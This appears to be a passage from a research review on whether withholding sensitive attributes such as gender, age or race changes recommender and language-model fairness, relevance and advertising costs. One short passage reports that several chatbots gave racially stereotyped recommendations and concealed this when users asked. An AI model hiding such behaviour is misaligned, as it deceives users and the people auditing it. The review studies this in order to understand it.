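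Erasure may also fail for new users. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, tested only people who were not in the training data. An attacker could still predict both gender and age from their best model with an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. They argue that studies reporting perfect removal on datasets like MovieLens usually tested users the model had already seen. Such a model can learn each known user's gender and cancel it out individually, without learning a general rule that works for new users.

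### Whether people then get equal recommendations

The 2023 survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* argues that neutral embeddings should lead to neutral recommendations. Vassøy and colleagues tested what happens when erasure is incomplete, as it was in nearly every test above. They trained several recommenders with different strengths of removal and ran two attacks on each, one on its embeddings and one on the 40 items it recommended to each user.

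Stronger removal generally made the lists more alike across groups, but how well an attribute could still be predicted from the embeddings was a poor guide to how alike the lists were. Two methods that left gender equally predictable could produce lists that differed by gender to different degrees. On MovieLens, the lists contained almost no information about gender or age once the AUC for predicting them from the embeddings had fallen to about 0.6. If the goal is equal recommendations, erasing more after that point could reduce relevance without making the lists more alike.

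This can happen because the embedding may hold information that never affects the ranking. If the last decimal place of one number in the embedding were even for women and odd for men, an attacker could read everyone's gender from it, but the scores would hardly change. Vassøy and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers may instead have been too weak to detect small differences between lists. In simple test cases, their neural network missed patterns they had planted.

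Women's and men's lists can also differ when the rule behind them ignores gender. Most recommenders leave out films the user has already seen. If 60 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men have seen *Dirty Dancing*, and the system recommends it to everyone else, it appears on the lists of 40 per cent of women and 80 per cent of men. Vassøy and colleagues found this effect in a system that recommended to each user the most popular items they had not seen.

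A company could also alter the lists directly. Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, replaced some recommendations with random items from a film catalogue. An attacker then had less success inferring gender from the lists, but the quality of the recommendations fell.

### Whether they get equal quality

Even identical recommendations can serve one group better than another. In the extreme case, a company gives every user the same embedding. An attacker could learn nothing from it, and everyone would get the same list, apart from films they had already seen, but that list would mostly suit the majority. *Beyond Parity* (2017) argues more generally that such equal treatment is appropriate only where preferences are unrelated to the attribute, and can otherwise seriously damage recommendations.

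Erasure also does not address the usual causes of unequal recommendation quality. If a service has fewer women than men among its users, it has less data on what women with unusual tastes like, and removing gender from the embeddings does not add to that data.

Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, checked this kind of claim by rerunning published methods under the same conditions. They found 15 relevant papers but could reproduce only eight of the methods. These eight generally had little effect on accuracy, but only a few reduced unfairness substantially, and they rarely improved both measures of it. The first measure was the gap in accuracy between two groups, which for systems that predict star ratings is the difference in typical error. The second was how much the distribution of predicted ratings differed between the groups, with 0 meaning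 identical distributions.

One of the eight methods, FairGo, uses adversarial training to filter gender or age out of embeddings. Another, by Kamishima and colleagues, instead penalises any dependence of the predictions on the attribute.

| Method and data | Gap in error, before and after | Difference in predicted ratings, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FairGo, films, gender | 0.038, 0.034 | 0.048, 0.045 |
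| FairGo, films, age | 0.040, 0.044 | 0.070, 0.074 |
| FairGo, music, gender | 0.151, 0.038 | 0.113, 0.113 |
| Kamishima and colleagues, films, gender | 0.029, 0.046 | 0.056, 0.032 |

FairGo hardly changed either measure for films. For music, it greatly narrowed the gap in error but left the predictions as dependent on gender as before. Its overall error also fell sharply, so the original model may have been poor, and the dataset had only 268 users. Kamishima and colleagues' method made the predictions for men and women more alike, but women, whose predictions were already less accurate, fell further behind in accuracy. These methods are older, but the last row shows that predictions can become more equal while their accuracy becomes less equal.

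### Erasing an attribute requires knowing it

Every removal method in this section needs the sensitive attribute for at least some users. The adversary is trained on users' true attributes, the distance penalty compares groups defined by the attribute, and LEGO takes users' attributes as an input. With Melchiorre and colleagues' switch, the service needs a user's gender to learn the weights that hide it. A company that has chosen not to collect data on race cannot use these methods to remove race. It could ask a sample of users to volunteer the information and apply what the model learns to everyone else, but Vassøy and colleagues' results suggest that some information about race would remain in the embeddings of people outside the sample.

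Keeping the attribute on the user's own device does not fully solve this. *FedAU2* is designed for systems in which each phone trains a shared model on its owner's history and sends the company only the model updates. When a phone also trains an adversary, those updates depend on the owner's true gender. Li, Fang and colleagues showed that a company could infer gender from the updates with up to 90 per cent accuracy, even if the embeddings no longer revealed it. Adding random noise to the adversary lowered the accuracy to 58 per cent in the same system. More noise hid gender better in the updates but made the adversary worse at removing it from the embeddings.

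## How much relevance is lost when the attribute is withheld, and who loses it?

Erasing a sensitive attribute from user embeddings usually lowers ranking accuracy by a few per cent. The milder step of deleting only the profile field may not lower accuracy at all for people with a long history. The loss can be larger for new users and for people whose needs depend on the attribute, and an average over all users can hide this. Advertisers' losses are harder to establish, because most published figures come from restrictions on far more data than one attribute.

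### Users with a history

The most direct test is to train the same recommender with and without the field. *Gender In Gender Out* (Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson, 2022) does this with a factorisation machine, a recommender that accepts profile fields as inputs alongside the user's history. It adds one field at a time, trains on older interactions and tests on the most recent 10 per cent. The table shows the results for gender, with NDCG calculated over lists of 50 items.

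| Dataset | Users | NDCG with gender | NDCG without gender | Effect of removal | Different items recommended, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 5,755 | 0.0731 | 0.0743 | +2% | 1,703, 1,988 |
| MovieLens 100K | 845 | 0.1042 | 0.0888 | −15% | 825, 970 |
| Last.fm (music) | 836 | 0.2082 | 0.1985 | −5% | 3,866, 4,508 |

Removing gender made recommendations slightly more accurate on the largest dataset and less accurate on the two small ones. Removing age raised accuracy by 3 per cent on the larger film dataset, MovieLens 1M, and lowered it by 11 per cent on the smaller one, MovieLens 100K.

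The 15 per cent loss probably overstates what gender reveals about taste in films. On the same dataset, adding users' US state to the recommender improved accuracy by 14 per cent, nearly as much as the 17 per cent from adding gender. There were only about 16 users per state, and taste in films is unlikely to vary that much between states. Some of the improvement may have come from how an extra input affected the model's training. On Last.fm, a different recommender with no profile fields scored 0.2061, which makes up most of the loss from removing gender.

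One benefit of removing gender was that the system recommended about 17 per cent more distinct items on all three datasets, probably because it relied less on what was popular with men or women in general. Slokom and colleagues also found that adding an attribute could make a user's recommendations reveal more about that attribute without making them more accurate.

A user's history makes the gender field largely redundant because, as *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) explains, the user embedding captures whatever gender reveals about the user's taste. An invented example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a service has equal numbers of women and men, and 60 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men like musicals. Musicals make up 30 per cent of the films watched by people who like them, and 5 per cent of those watched by everyone else. The table gives the chance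 that a user likes musicals, given the information the service has.

| Films watched | Musicals among them | Known to be a woman | Known to be a man | Gender unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 2 | 96% | 78% | 91% |
| 10 | 4 | 99.7% | 98.1% | 99.3% |

Learning the user's gender moves the estimate by 20 points before they have watched anything, but by about one point at most after they have watched ten films.

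Real histories are much longer than ten films, and most of what they contain is redundant too. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) tested how much of a user's history a simple film recommender could do without. The most effective method discarded about 98 per cent of the history and kept 99 per cent of the performance. If a few well-chosen films can replace hundreds, adding gender to a full history is unlikely to help much. *Affective Music Recommendation* (2026) removed inputs from a music system one at a time. Predictions became significantly worse without the user's history or past feedback, but removing any other input made no significant difference. This is only indirect evidence about age or gender, but it fits Netflix's description of demographic data as nearly irrelevant.

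However, a user's history helps predict only the kinds of thing it covers. Knowing which films someone has watched may help a lot in predicting which others they would like, but very little in predicting what they need from a pharmacy.

### New users

A system may have nothing but a profile to go on when a user is new. *Cold-start recommendations in Collective Matrix Factorization* (Cortes, 2018) tested recommenders that can use background details about users who have not yet rated anything. The recommendations for these users were better than giving everyone the same list, but not as good as those for users with a history. The version that did best for new users often did worse for existing ones, so a company that tunes its system for new users may lose some accuracy for the rest.

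Withholding demographics therefore reduces relevance at this stage, but how much depends on what else the service could ask. *Towards Next-Generation Recommender Systems* (2025) gave language models either a user's demographic details or their stated interests and asked for recommendations. The models given demographics found a smaller share of the items the user would have liked (lower recall), though a similar share of their suggestions were relevant. A service may therefore learn more by asking new users to name a few favourite films than by asking their age and gender.

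Rombach and colleagues' news recommender lost about 10 per cent of clicks without the sensitive attribute, but it never learned about individual visitors. In a system that does, the loss shrinks as each visitor clicks more.

No published live test appears to have withheld a single attribute from an established recommender while leaving everything else unchanged. The closest is *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026). Thompson sampling starts with a guess about how popular each item will be and corrects it as clicks arrive. A version whose starting guesses took account of gender had higher click rates than the baseline, mainly among male users, with the largest rise (13.8 per cent) among those aged 17 and under. This measures the value of a language model's guesses about men and women before much click data exists, so a mature system that lost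 its gender field would probably lose much less relevance.

### What advertisers pay

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest experiment on advertisers' costs, which included more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. The experiment concerned data about what people do outside those platforms. Many advertisers install Meta code on their websites that reports purchases to the company, which can then look for people likely to buy. Without those reports, Meta can still look for people likely to click, because clicks happen on its own platforms.

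An earlier draft, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), describes the design. The researchers took campaigns that aimed for purchases and switched a small fraction of their traffic to aim for clicks. In both versions, they also withheld the ads from a random group of users, to find out how many people would have bought anyway. Each version needed its own comparison group because the two selected different people. The outcome was the cost of each incremental customer:

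cost per incremental customer = spending ÷ (buyers in the group with ads − buyers in an equally large group without them)

For example, if an advertiser spends $400, and 110 people buy in the group shown ads and 100 in the group not shown them, the ads have gained ten customers at $40 each. In the experiment, the median cost per customer gained was $38.16 with offsite data. The median loss in effectiveness would raise that to $49.93, an increase of 31 per cent. Small advertisers lost disproportionately. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta, which has a commercial interest in the value of this data, but random assignment and the number of advertisers make the result hard to dismiss.

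The experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues provides almost no evidence about the value of gender or age. They withheld records of purchases and other actions on advertisers' sites, which are probably the best available guide to who will buy. They did not remove demographic data from either arm of the experiment. The experiment also held the rest of the market fixed, so it does not measure how prices or targeting methods would adjust if every advertiser lost the same data.

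*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* reports an experiment with 555,800 customers of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, in which researchers banned the algorithm that recommends products on the home page from using any personal data. Clicks, browsing and sales fell sharply, and recommendations became concentrated on fewer products. Purchases fell by 81 per cent, according to Harvard Business Review (2024). The ban covered only the home page, so some customers may have found the same products by searching.

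Alibaba's ban covered all personal data, so its 81 per cent loss is a ceiling on the loss from removing gender alone, provided that extra data never makes a system worse. That ceiling is too high to be useful, because the loss from removing gender could be anywhere below it, including zero. Wernerfelt and colleagues' 31 per cent is not a ceiling, because the data they withheld did not include gender. The gift-card experiment tests the question more directly. Removing age, race and gender barely changed efficiency, although personalisation gained little there in the first place.

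Neundorf and Öztürk (2023), in *How to improve representativeness and cost-effectiveness in samples recruited through meta*, tested demographic targeting in live campaigns advertising a political survey in four countries in early 2021. One version had no demographic targeting. Another divided the same budget among 18 ads, one for each combination of age group, gender and education. The cost per woman in the table is calculated from the reported spending, sample sizes and percentages.

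| Country | Cost per completed survey, untargeted | Cost per completed survey, targeted | Cost per woman recruited, untargeted | Cost per woman recruited, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £0.25 | £0.47 | £0.64 | £0.96 |
| Turkey | £0.19 | £0.25 | £0.77 | £0.65 |
| Spain | £0.85 | £1.06 | £2.08 | £2.12 |
| Czech Republic | £0.77 | £1.08 | £3.87 | £2.03 |

Advertisers that would accept any respondent paid less without targeting. Targeting splits the budget into small parts, which slows down Meta's learning, and it directs the ads towards people who are less likely to respond. Without targeting, the ads recruited mostly older, male graduates. In the Czech Republic, women made up 20 per cent of the untargeted sample and 53 per cent of the targeted one, so recruiting each woman cost almost twice as much without targeting. In Spain, the same budget recruited about 23 people aged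 18 to 34 without targeting and about 79 with it.

Removing demographic options could therefore save money for a business that wants any customer but raise costs for one that needs a particular group, such as the employer mentioned earlier that wants to reach women because few of them apply. However, Meta's delivery system could use age and gender in both versions, so the test measures only what the options are worth to the advertiser.

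### Charities and health campaigns after 2022

On 19 January 2022, Meta began withdrawing targeting options that referred to sensitive topics such as health and religion, including "Lung cancer awareness" and "World Diabetes Day" (Meta, 2021). Charities and health researchers had used such options to find the people they wanted to help. Several have described the effects of the change, but none has published a comparison of costs before and after.

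Climate groups complained within weeks. Renwick (2022), in *Facebook's New Ad Policies Make It Harder for Climate Groups*, quotes campaigners who could no longer target people interested in the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, although "Shell" and "Chevron" were still available. "Climate change" was also removed, though "solar energy" remained. The groups had also used interests to exclude hostile audiences, such as fans of the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh. Renwick notes that labour unions and conservative interests such as the Heritage Foundation disappeared too, so both sides of politics were affected. The rule looked neutral but still favoured oil companies, which could reach their supporters and customers through brand names.

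For health campaigns, the available figures are projections. In April 2021, Hanna, Saleh and colleagues set up a Facebook ad for HIV testing but did not launch it (*Reaching Populations at Risk for HIV Through Targeted Facebook Advertisements*, 2023). They aimed it at men in the United States with interests such as "same-sex marriage" and "LGBT community", and Facebook estimated a potential audience of about 16 million. They estimated an average advertising cost of $19 per new diagnosis for many small ads and $167 for one national ad, based on Facebook's click forecasts, an industry figure for how many clicks lead to action, and official rates of positive tests. The ninefold difference comes from how they divided the budget, so such estimates are sensitive to how a campaign is set up.

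Hanna and colleagues did not price the same ad without the interests. *Simulating Facebook Advertisements to Establish Cost per New HIV Diagnosis* made that comparison and found targeted ads more cost-effective, but it too relied on Facebook's estimates rather than running ads.

*Limited Interaction Targeted Epidemiology of HIV* describes another HIV project, for which Facebook and Instagram removed targeting by sexual orientation before recruitment began. The researchers instead used keywords for media and consumer goods popular with LGBTQ people, which are proxies that a company could also use to exclude the same people. The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove Sensitive Ads. Here's What It Left Behind* (2022) found that obvious proxies for race, religion, health conditions and sexual orientation were still available to advertisers more than three months after the removal. Any change in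 costs during that period would therefore understate the effect of a complete removal.

*Nominal Versus Realized Costs of Recruiting and Retaining a National Sample*, a study of sexual minority adolescents recruited in 2018 and 2019, predicts that broader ads will cost more because more of the people who respond will be ineligible. But it says they may also produce more inclusive samples, since researchers would no longer depend on Facebook to decide who belongs in an interest group.

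Sector-wide figures cannot show how much the removal cost. M+R's *MR Benchmarks 2023* (2023) reports that nonprofits spent 28 per cent more on digital advertising in 2022, and that ads on Meta brought in 50 cents for every dollar spent. Too much else had changed to attribute either figure to the removal. In 2021, for example, Apple made it easier for iPhone users to refuse tracking across apps.

### How the loss is spread

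Suppose a grocery app has 1,000 users, 50 of whom eat only halal food. Removing religion from the app's data makes the rankings 40 per cent less accurate for those 50 and leaves them unchanged for everyone else. If the rankings were equally accurate for all users beforehand, average accuracy falls by 2 per cent. A loss of that size would look negligible in most of the studies above, even though the app would have become much less useful to the 50 people affected.

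Withholding ethnicity or sex could make recommendations less relevant for hair products, where what suits a customer often varies with ethnicity, and for health services for one sex, such as cervical screening. A customer who buys halal meat a few times soon gets better suggestions, because the purchases reveal the need (and act as a proxy for religion). Browsing and purchase history helps least with needs that arise once or rarely. If a woman has never looked up cervical screening, her history gives no sign that it is relevant to her, yet she may benefit most from a reminder. Published comparisons seldom report results for such cases, so the size of these losses is largely unknown.

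Studies of broader restrictions show that losses can fall unevenly. In the Alibaba experiment, the harm was greater for niche merchants and for the customers who had most to gain from online shopping. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) tested differential privacy, which adds random noise to the data or the training process so that no one person's record has much influence on the result. One recommender lost less than 10 per cent of its accuracy at a fairly strong privacy setting. Two others lost more, especially for users with niche preferences, and the accuracy of a fourth fell sharply for groups with little data.

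However, the users who lose most do not necessarily share a sensitive attribute. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) found that recommendation quality differed by age and gender, but that users' activity and the popularity of their choices also strongly predicted it. A man with unusual tastes could lose more from a restriction than a woman with common ones.

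Adding an attribute can also make predictions worse for some groups, in which case withholding it would help them. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, demonstrated this with medical models. One of them screened 1,152 patients for sleep apnoea, with and without their sex and age group:

| Group | Patients | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
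|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The model improved overall but became less accurate for men under 30 and women over 60. It made only about five more mistakes across those two groups, which would be weak evidence alone. But Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated the test on six clinical datasets with the same standard type of model, and on four of them the error rate rose significantly for at least one group.

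This can happen because a simple model adds one adjustment for being a woman to another for being young, so it cannot represent a combined effect that differs from their sum. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an artificial example with 101 patients. All 25 young men and all 25 older women are ill, while all 24 young women and all 27 older men are healthy. A model without sex or age predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 mistakes. The best simple model with both attributes makes only 24 mistakes, but all of them are about young women, for whom the first model's predictions were correct.

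A more flexible model could represent it, and many modern recommenders are flexible enough. But the most flexible option, training a separate model for each group, did not solve the problem in the clinical data because some groups were too small to learn from. The comment recommender discussed earlier also had effects in opposite directions for different combinations of age and gender, so the problem is probably not limited to medicine.

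### Whether a click is a benefit

Most of these studies count clicks, purchases or films watched, and treat more of them as better for the user. Neundorf and Öztürk's campaigns show that clicks can mislead even advertisers. In Turkey, they spent the same amount on ads that Meta optimised for clicks and ads that it optimised for completed surveys. The click campaign produced 17,906 clicks but only 203 completed surveys, while the survey campaign produced 4,603 clicks and 1,678 completed surveys. Among people who finished the survey, 52 per cent of those recruited through the click campaign passed an attention check, compared with 79 per cent of those recruited through the survey campaign.

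A measured drop in clicks may therefore not be a loss to anyone. In the comment experiment, basing the starting guesses on the content of comments instead of gender made people less likely to click overall. But in some groups, those who did click were more likely to take a further action.

Purchases are a better measure for advertisers, but a purchase can still leave the buyer worse off, as when a student pays for an expensive course at a for-profit college and it doesn't improve their earnings. Wernerfelt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much consumers value privacy or benefit from more relevant ads. A user who would rather not see ads related to an illness may prefer a less relevant page, but the usual accuracy measures would not count that as an improvement.

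A company that judges the removal of a sensitive attribute by average clicks could overlook the most harmful losses in relevance and exaggerate trivial ones. A reminder about cancer screening, for example, may get few clicks but matter more to one reader than a hundred shoe ads.

### Letting users choose

A company could leave the attribute out by default and use it only for people who volunteer it. In theory, those who gain from disclosing would do so, and everyone else would keep their privacy. Suriyakumar and colleagues set out two conditions that a model must meet for each group before its members have reason to answer truthfully:

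- error when the group reports its attribute ≤ error when it reports nothing
- error when the group reports its attribute ≤ error when it claims to belong to another group

A company can measure how much relevance is lost, and who loses it, by training one additional model without the attribute. In a model that predicted deaths among patients with kidney injury, the error for men whose race was recorded as "other" would have fallen by 5.6 percentage points if they had reported any other race. If the question were optional, such patients would get more accurate predictions by leaving it blank or lying. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest using the model without the attribute for any group that does not benefit from including it.

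Even when both conditions are met, people may not disclose anything, because they don't know they would benefit or don't trust the company with the answer. When better recommendations require data from a small group, each member also depends on others in the group opting in.

Leaving the question blank does not fully protect someone's privacy either. Suppose a service has 500 men and 500 women, and 400 of the women state their gender because it improves their recommendations, while none of the men do. Of the 600 people who left the field blank, 500 are men, so the service can guess that a blank means "male" and be right 83 per cent of the time. To prevent this, the service would have to avoid using the blank as an input. It would also have to keep the volunteered answers out of other decisions, because someone who states their religion to get halal recipes has not agreed to let it affect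 which job ads they see.

Often the company can ask about the need instead. A grocery app can offer a halal filter, and a shop can ask about hair type. These answers are a more accurate guide to what someone needs than the attribute is, since not every Muslim keeps halal and hair varies widely within any ethnic group. Asking also helps people outside the group who have the same need. The answers would still be proxies for the attribute, and using a halal filter reveals a good deal about a person's religion, but users would know what they had disclosed and could switch the filter off.

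## Do language models personalise by group when they are not told the user's group?

Language models can give different answers to different groups even when users have not said which group they belong to. A user's name, dialect and choice of topics can act as proxies for a sensitive attribute, and an assistant with memory can combine them over months. The differences in answers are tiny in some tests and large in others, depending on the model, the task and the proxy.

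### From profile fields to free text

Unlike a conventional recommender, a language model learns associations from its training text, including stereotypes about what women, older people or Muslims enjoy. It can therefore recommend songs from a single typed request, with no record of the user.

An engineer can delete the gender field from a conventional recommender, but a chat has no such field. A user who writes "my husband and I want a quiet hotel" hints at their gender in the same sentence as the request.

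Some assistants also have a memory of saved notes about the user, which they consult in later chats. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 such notes from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of them without a request from the user. Personal data, as European law defines it, appeared in 28 per cent of the notes, though that category covers names and locations as well as health or religion. Psychological insights about the user appeared in 52 per cent.

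Giving a model more information about the user does not always improve its answers. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that adding user profiles to memory significantly changed how well 11 of 15 models performed on tests of emotional understanding, and nearly all of those 11 got worse.

### The same request, with and without the attribute

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* They asked ChatGPT for 20 songs on behalf of a fan of a particular singer, then repeated the request for a "female" fan, a "male" fan and so on. The test covered eight attributes, 500 singers and 500 film directors.

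For each group, they measured how similar its list was to the neutral one. One of their measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of items on both lists by the number of different items on the two lists combined. Suppose the neutral list shares 16 of its 20 songs with the men's list and 10 with the women's. The similarities are 16 / 24 = 0.67 for men and 10 / 30 = 0.33 for women. The unfairness score is the difference between the most and least similar groups:

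unfairness = highest similarity − lowest similarity = 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.33 (before rounding)

In this example, a woman who does not mention her gender gets a list closer to the one for men. This happens because the model recommends for a default user, much as the blind news recommender described earlier featured what the majority liked. It does not depend on the model inferring that she is a woman. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT was unfair by this measure on several of the attributes.

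*CFaiRLLM* (2024) objects that a woman who mentions her gender may want it to affect the list, in which case the test counts successful personalisation as unfairness. The unfairness score can also be misleadingly low, because if every group's list has nothing in common with the neutral one, all the similarities are zero and so is the score.

### Names and dialect

To study what happens when users only hint at an attribute, researchers replace the stated attribute with a clue, such as a first name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) took real ChatGPT prompts and generated a pair of answers to each, one for a user with a typically male name and one for a user with a typically female name. A language model then judged whether the pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. One prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood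 education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting teaching projects to women and engineering projects to men would count as a stereotype. Because answers vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the number of pairs that reversed a stereotype from the number that reinforced it.

On random English prompts, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent for all six models. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2 per cent when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The other models stayed below 1 per cent on all 66 tasks. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality. They also found that the later stages of training, which steer a model towards preferred answers, made the bias roughly 3 to 12 times smaller.

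These results are reassuring about names, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names misses any bias related to how people write or what they write about. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names with other clues to a user's race and gender. They put 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, asking questions whose answers should not depend on race or gender, such as whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer had broken the law.

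The researchers also asked the models to infer the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often two of the models identified a user as Black when the prompt contained a clue that the user was Black.

| Clue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated in memory | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
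| An earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

The models rarely identified a user's race from an indirect clue, but the clue could still change their advice. One model, OLMo 2, never identified a user as Black from dialect, but its answers to questions in African American English differed by 4 to 8 per cent from its answers to the same questions in standard English. A language model can therefore treat groups differently without predicting who belongs to them, as can an ad system that predicts clicks.

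Names and earlier conversations produced little average difference between Black and white users, but dialect and stated race often produced a difference. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, results favoured Black users with at least one clue and white users with another. The same was true of men and women. An auditor who used only one clue would have contradicted the majority of clues about 32 per cent of the time for race and 23 per cent for gender. Finding little bias in a test of names is therefore weak evidence about users who write in a dialect.

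### What a longer conversation reveals

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied how stereotypes build up over a conversation. They simulated 14,000 chats with three small open models. In some chats the user stated an attribute, and in others they only mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a group. They then trained a classifier to infer the user's group from the model's internal state, much as an attacker infers gender from a user embedding.

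After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the classifier identified the user as Asian in 98.8 per cent of chats with Gemma 2, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero. When users stated their gender and then discussed hobbies typical of another, the classifier still read the wrong gender from Llama's internal state in up to 38.6 per cent of chats.

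When the simulated user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 per cent of the time, so asking them directly would not have revealed the problem. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar lack of openness in several popular chatbots. They gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their race or only implied it, and their replies concealed this when users asked.

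Simulated users who discuss only stereotypes are an extreme case. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used real chat histories donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that a filter flagged as stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked the open model Llama 3.3 to infer three attributes from the rest.

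| Attribute | F1-score | F1-score if always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age (4 groups) | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model could reliably identify a user's country or gender, the first 5 per cent of that user's messages was usually enough. It did better than the models in the previous test partly because it had months of messages rather than one earlier conversation, and because the researchers asked it for a best guess.

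The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to classify users who asked technical questions as men and fluent English speakers as American. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men and did not identify any user aged 45 or over. If an assistant used such guesses to recommend jobs, it might show a female programmer the same jobs as a man but show different ones to a woman with more stereotypical interests.

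The study also suggests that filtering out explicit statements of attributes such as gender and age would remove little of the personal information in users' messages. About a third of the 1.24 million messages in the full collection contained personal information, but only 0.3 per cent of those stated the user's gender and 1.5 per cent their age. Most revealed something about work, habits or mood, which an assistant often needs to know in order to help.

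### A film recommender with and without gender in the prompt

Most of these studies have no record of what each user wanted, so they cannot show how removing the attribute affects relevance. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both bias and relevance on the MovieLens 1M film ratings. It started from BIGRec, which turns a user's viewing history into a written prompt, trains Llama 3.1 to write the title of the next film, and finds the films in the catalogue that most closely match that title.

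They tested one version whose prompts included the user's gender and one whose prompts did not. They also tried three ways of reducing bias:

- Masking deletes gender from the prompts of a model trained with it.
- Adversarial training works much as it does on user embeddings.
- Their own method, FUDLR, estimates which training examples contribute most to the gap between men and women. It then adjusts the model once to approximate what it would have learned without them.

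The table gives results for lists of 20 films. The parity gap measures how differently the system recommends films to men and women, where 0 means no difference.

| Gender in the prompt? | Treatment | Hit rate | Gap in hit rate between men and women | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 3.36% | 0.93 points | 0.097 |
| No | Adversarial training | 3.16% | 1.24 points | 0.120 |
| No | FUDLR | 3.40% | 0.58 points | 0.096 |
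| Yes | None | 3.32% | 0.07 points | 0.094 |
| Yes | Masking | 2.92% | 0.11 points | 0.097 |
| Yes | FUDLR | 3.42% | 0.50 points | 0.092 |

Leaving gender out of the prompt did not make the recommendations for men and women more alike. The parity gap was 0.097 without gender and 0.094 with it. Presumably the viewing histories already contained most of what gender would have added. The gap in hit rate was larger without gender, at more than a quarter of the average hit rate. That comparison is less certain, because a hit rate of 3.36 per cent in 5,000 test cases is only 168 hits.

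The model trained without gender was about as accurate as the one trained with it. Masking gender in the prompts after training lowered the hit rate by 12 per cent, probably because the model had learned to rely on it. A company that deletes an attribute from its prompts without retraining could therefore make its results less relevant without making them fairer.

When gender was not in the prompt, FUDLR narrowed the gap in hit rate by 37 per cent and raised accuracy slightly, from 3.36 to 3.40 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that reducing unfairness and improving recommendations go together on this dataset. But the increase amounts to only two more hits in 5,000 cases, and it may not come from the reduction in bias, because FUDLR also selects the examples partly to preserve accuracy. In a separate test on the over-recommendation of popular films, a version optimised only for fairness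 lowered the hit rate for lists of five films from 2.20 to 1.84 per cent.

FUDLR barely changed the parity gap, and it widened the gap in hit rate when the prompt included gender. It also requires data on users' gender during training to calculate the gap.

### Telling the model to ignore the attribute

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes far fewer resources than retraining, and users can do it themselves. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, tested such instructions on job and news recommendations from three small open models. Each prompt listed ten items from a real user's history. The researchers hinted at gender by replacing "this user" with "her", "him" or "them", and at age with phrases such as "a senior citizen".

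They tried three instructions. One told the model it was an unbiased recommender, another asked it to reflect on possible biases, and the third named the attribute it should not be biased on. The table shows the unfairness score for job recommendations, calculated with Jaccard similarity as in the earlier example.

| Model and attribute | No instruction | Unbiased role | Reflect on bias | Attribute named |
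|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, gender | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Llama 3.1, gender | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Mistral, gender | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| Gemma 2, age | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.1, age | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Mistral, age | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |

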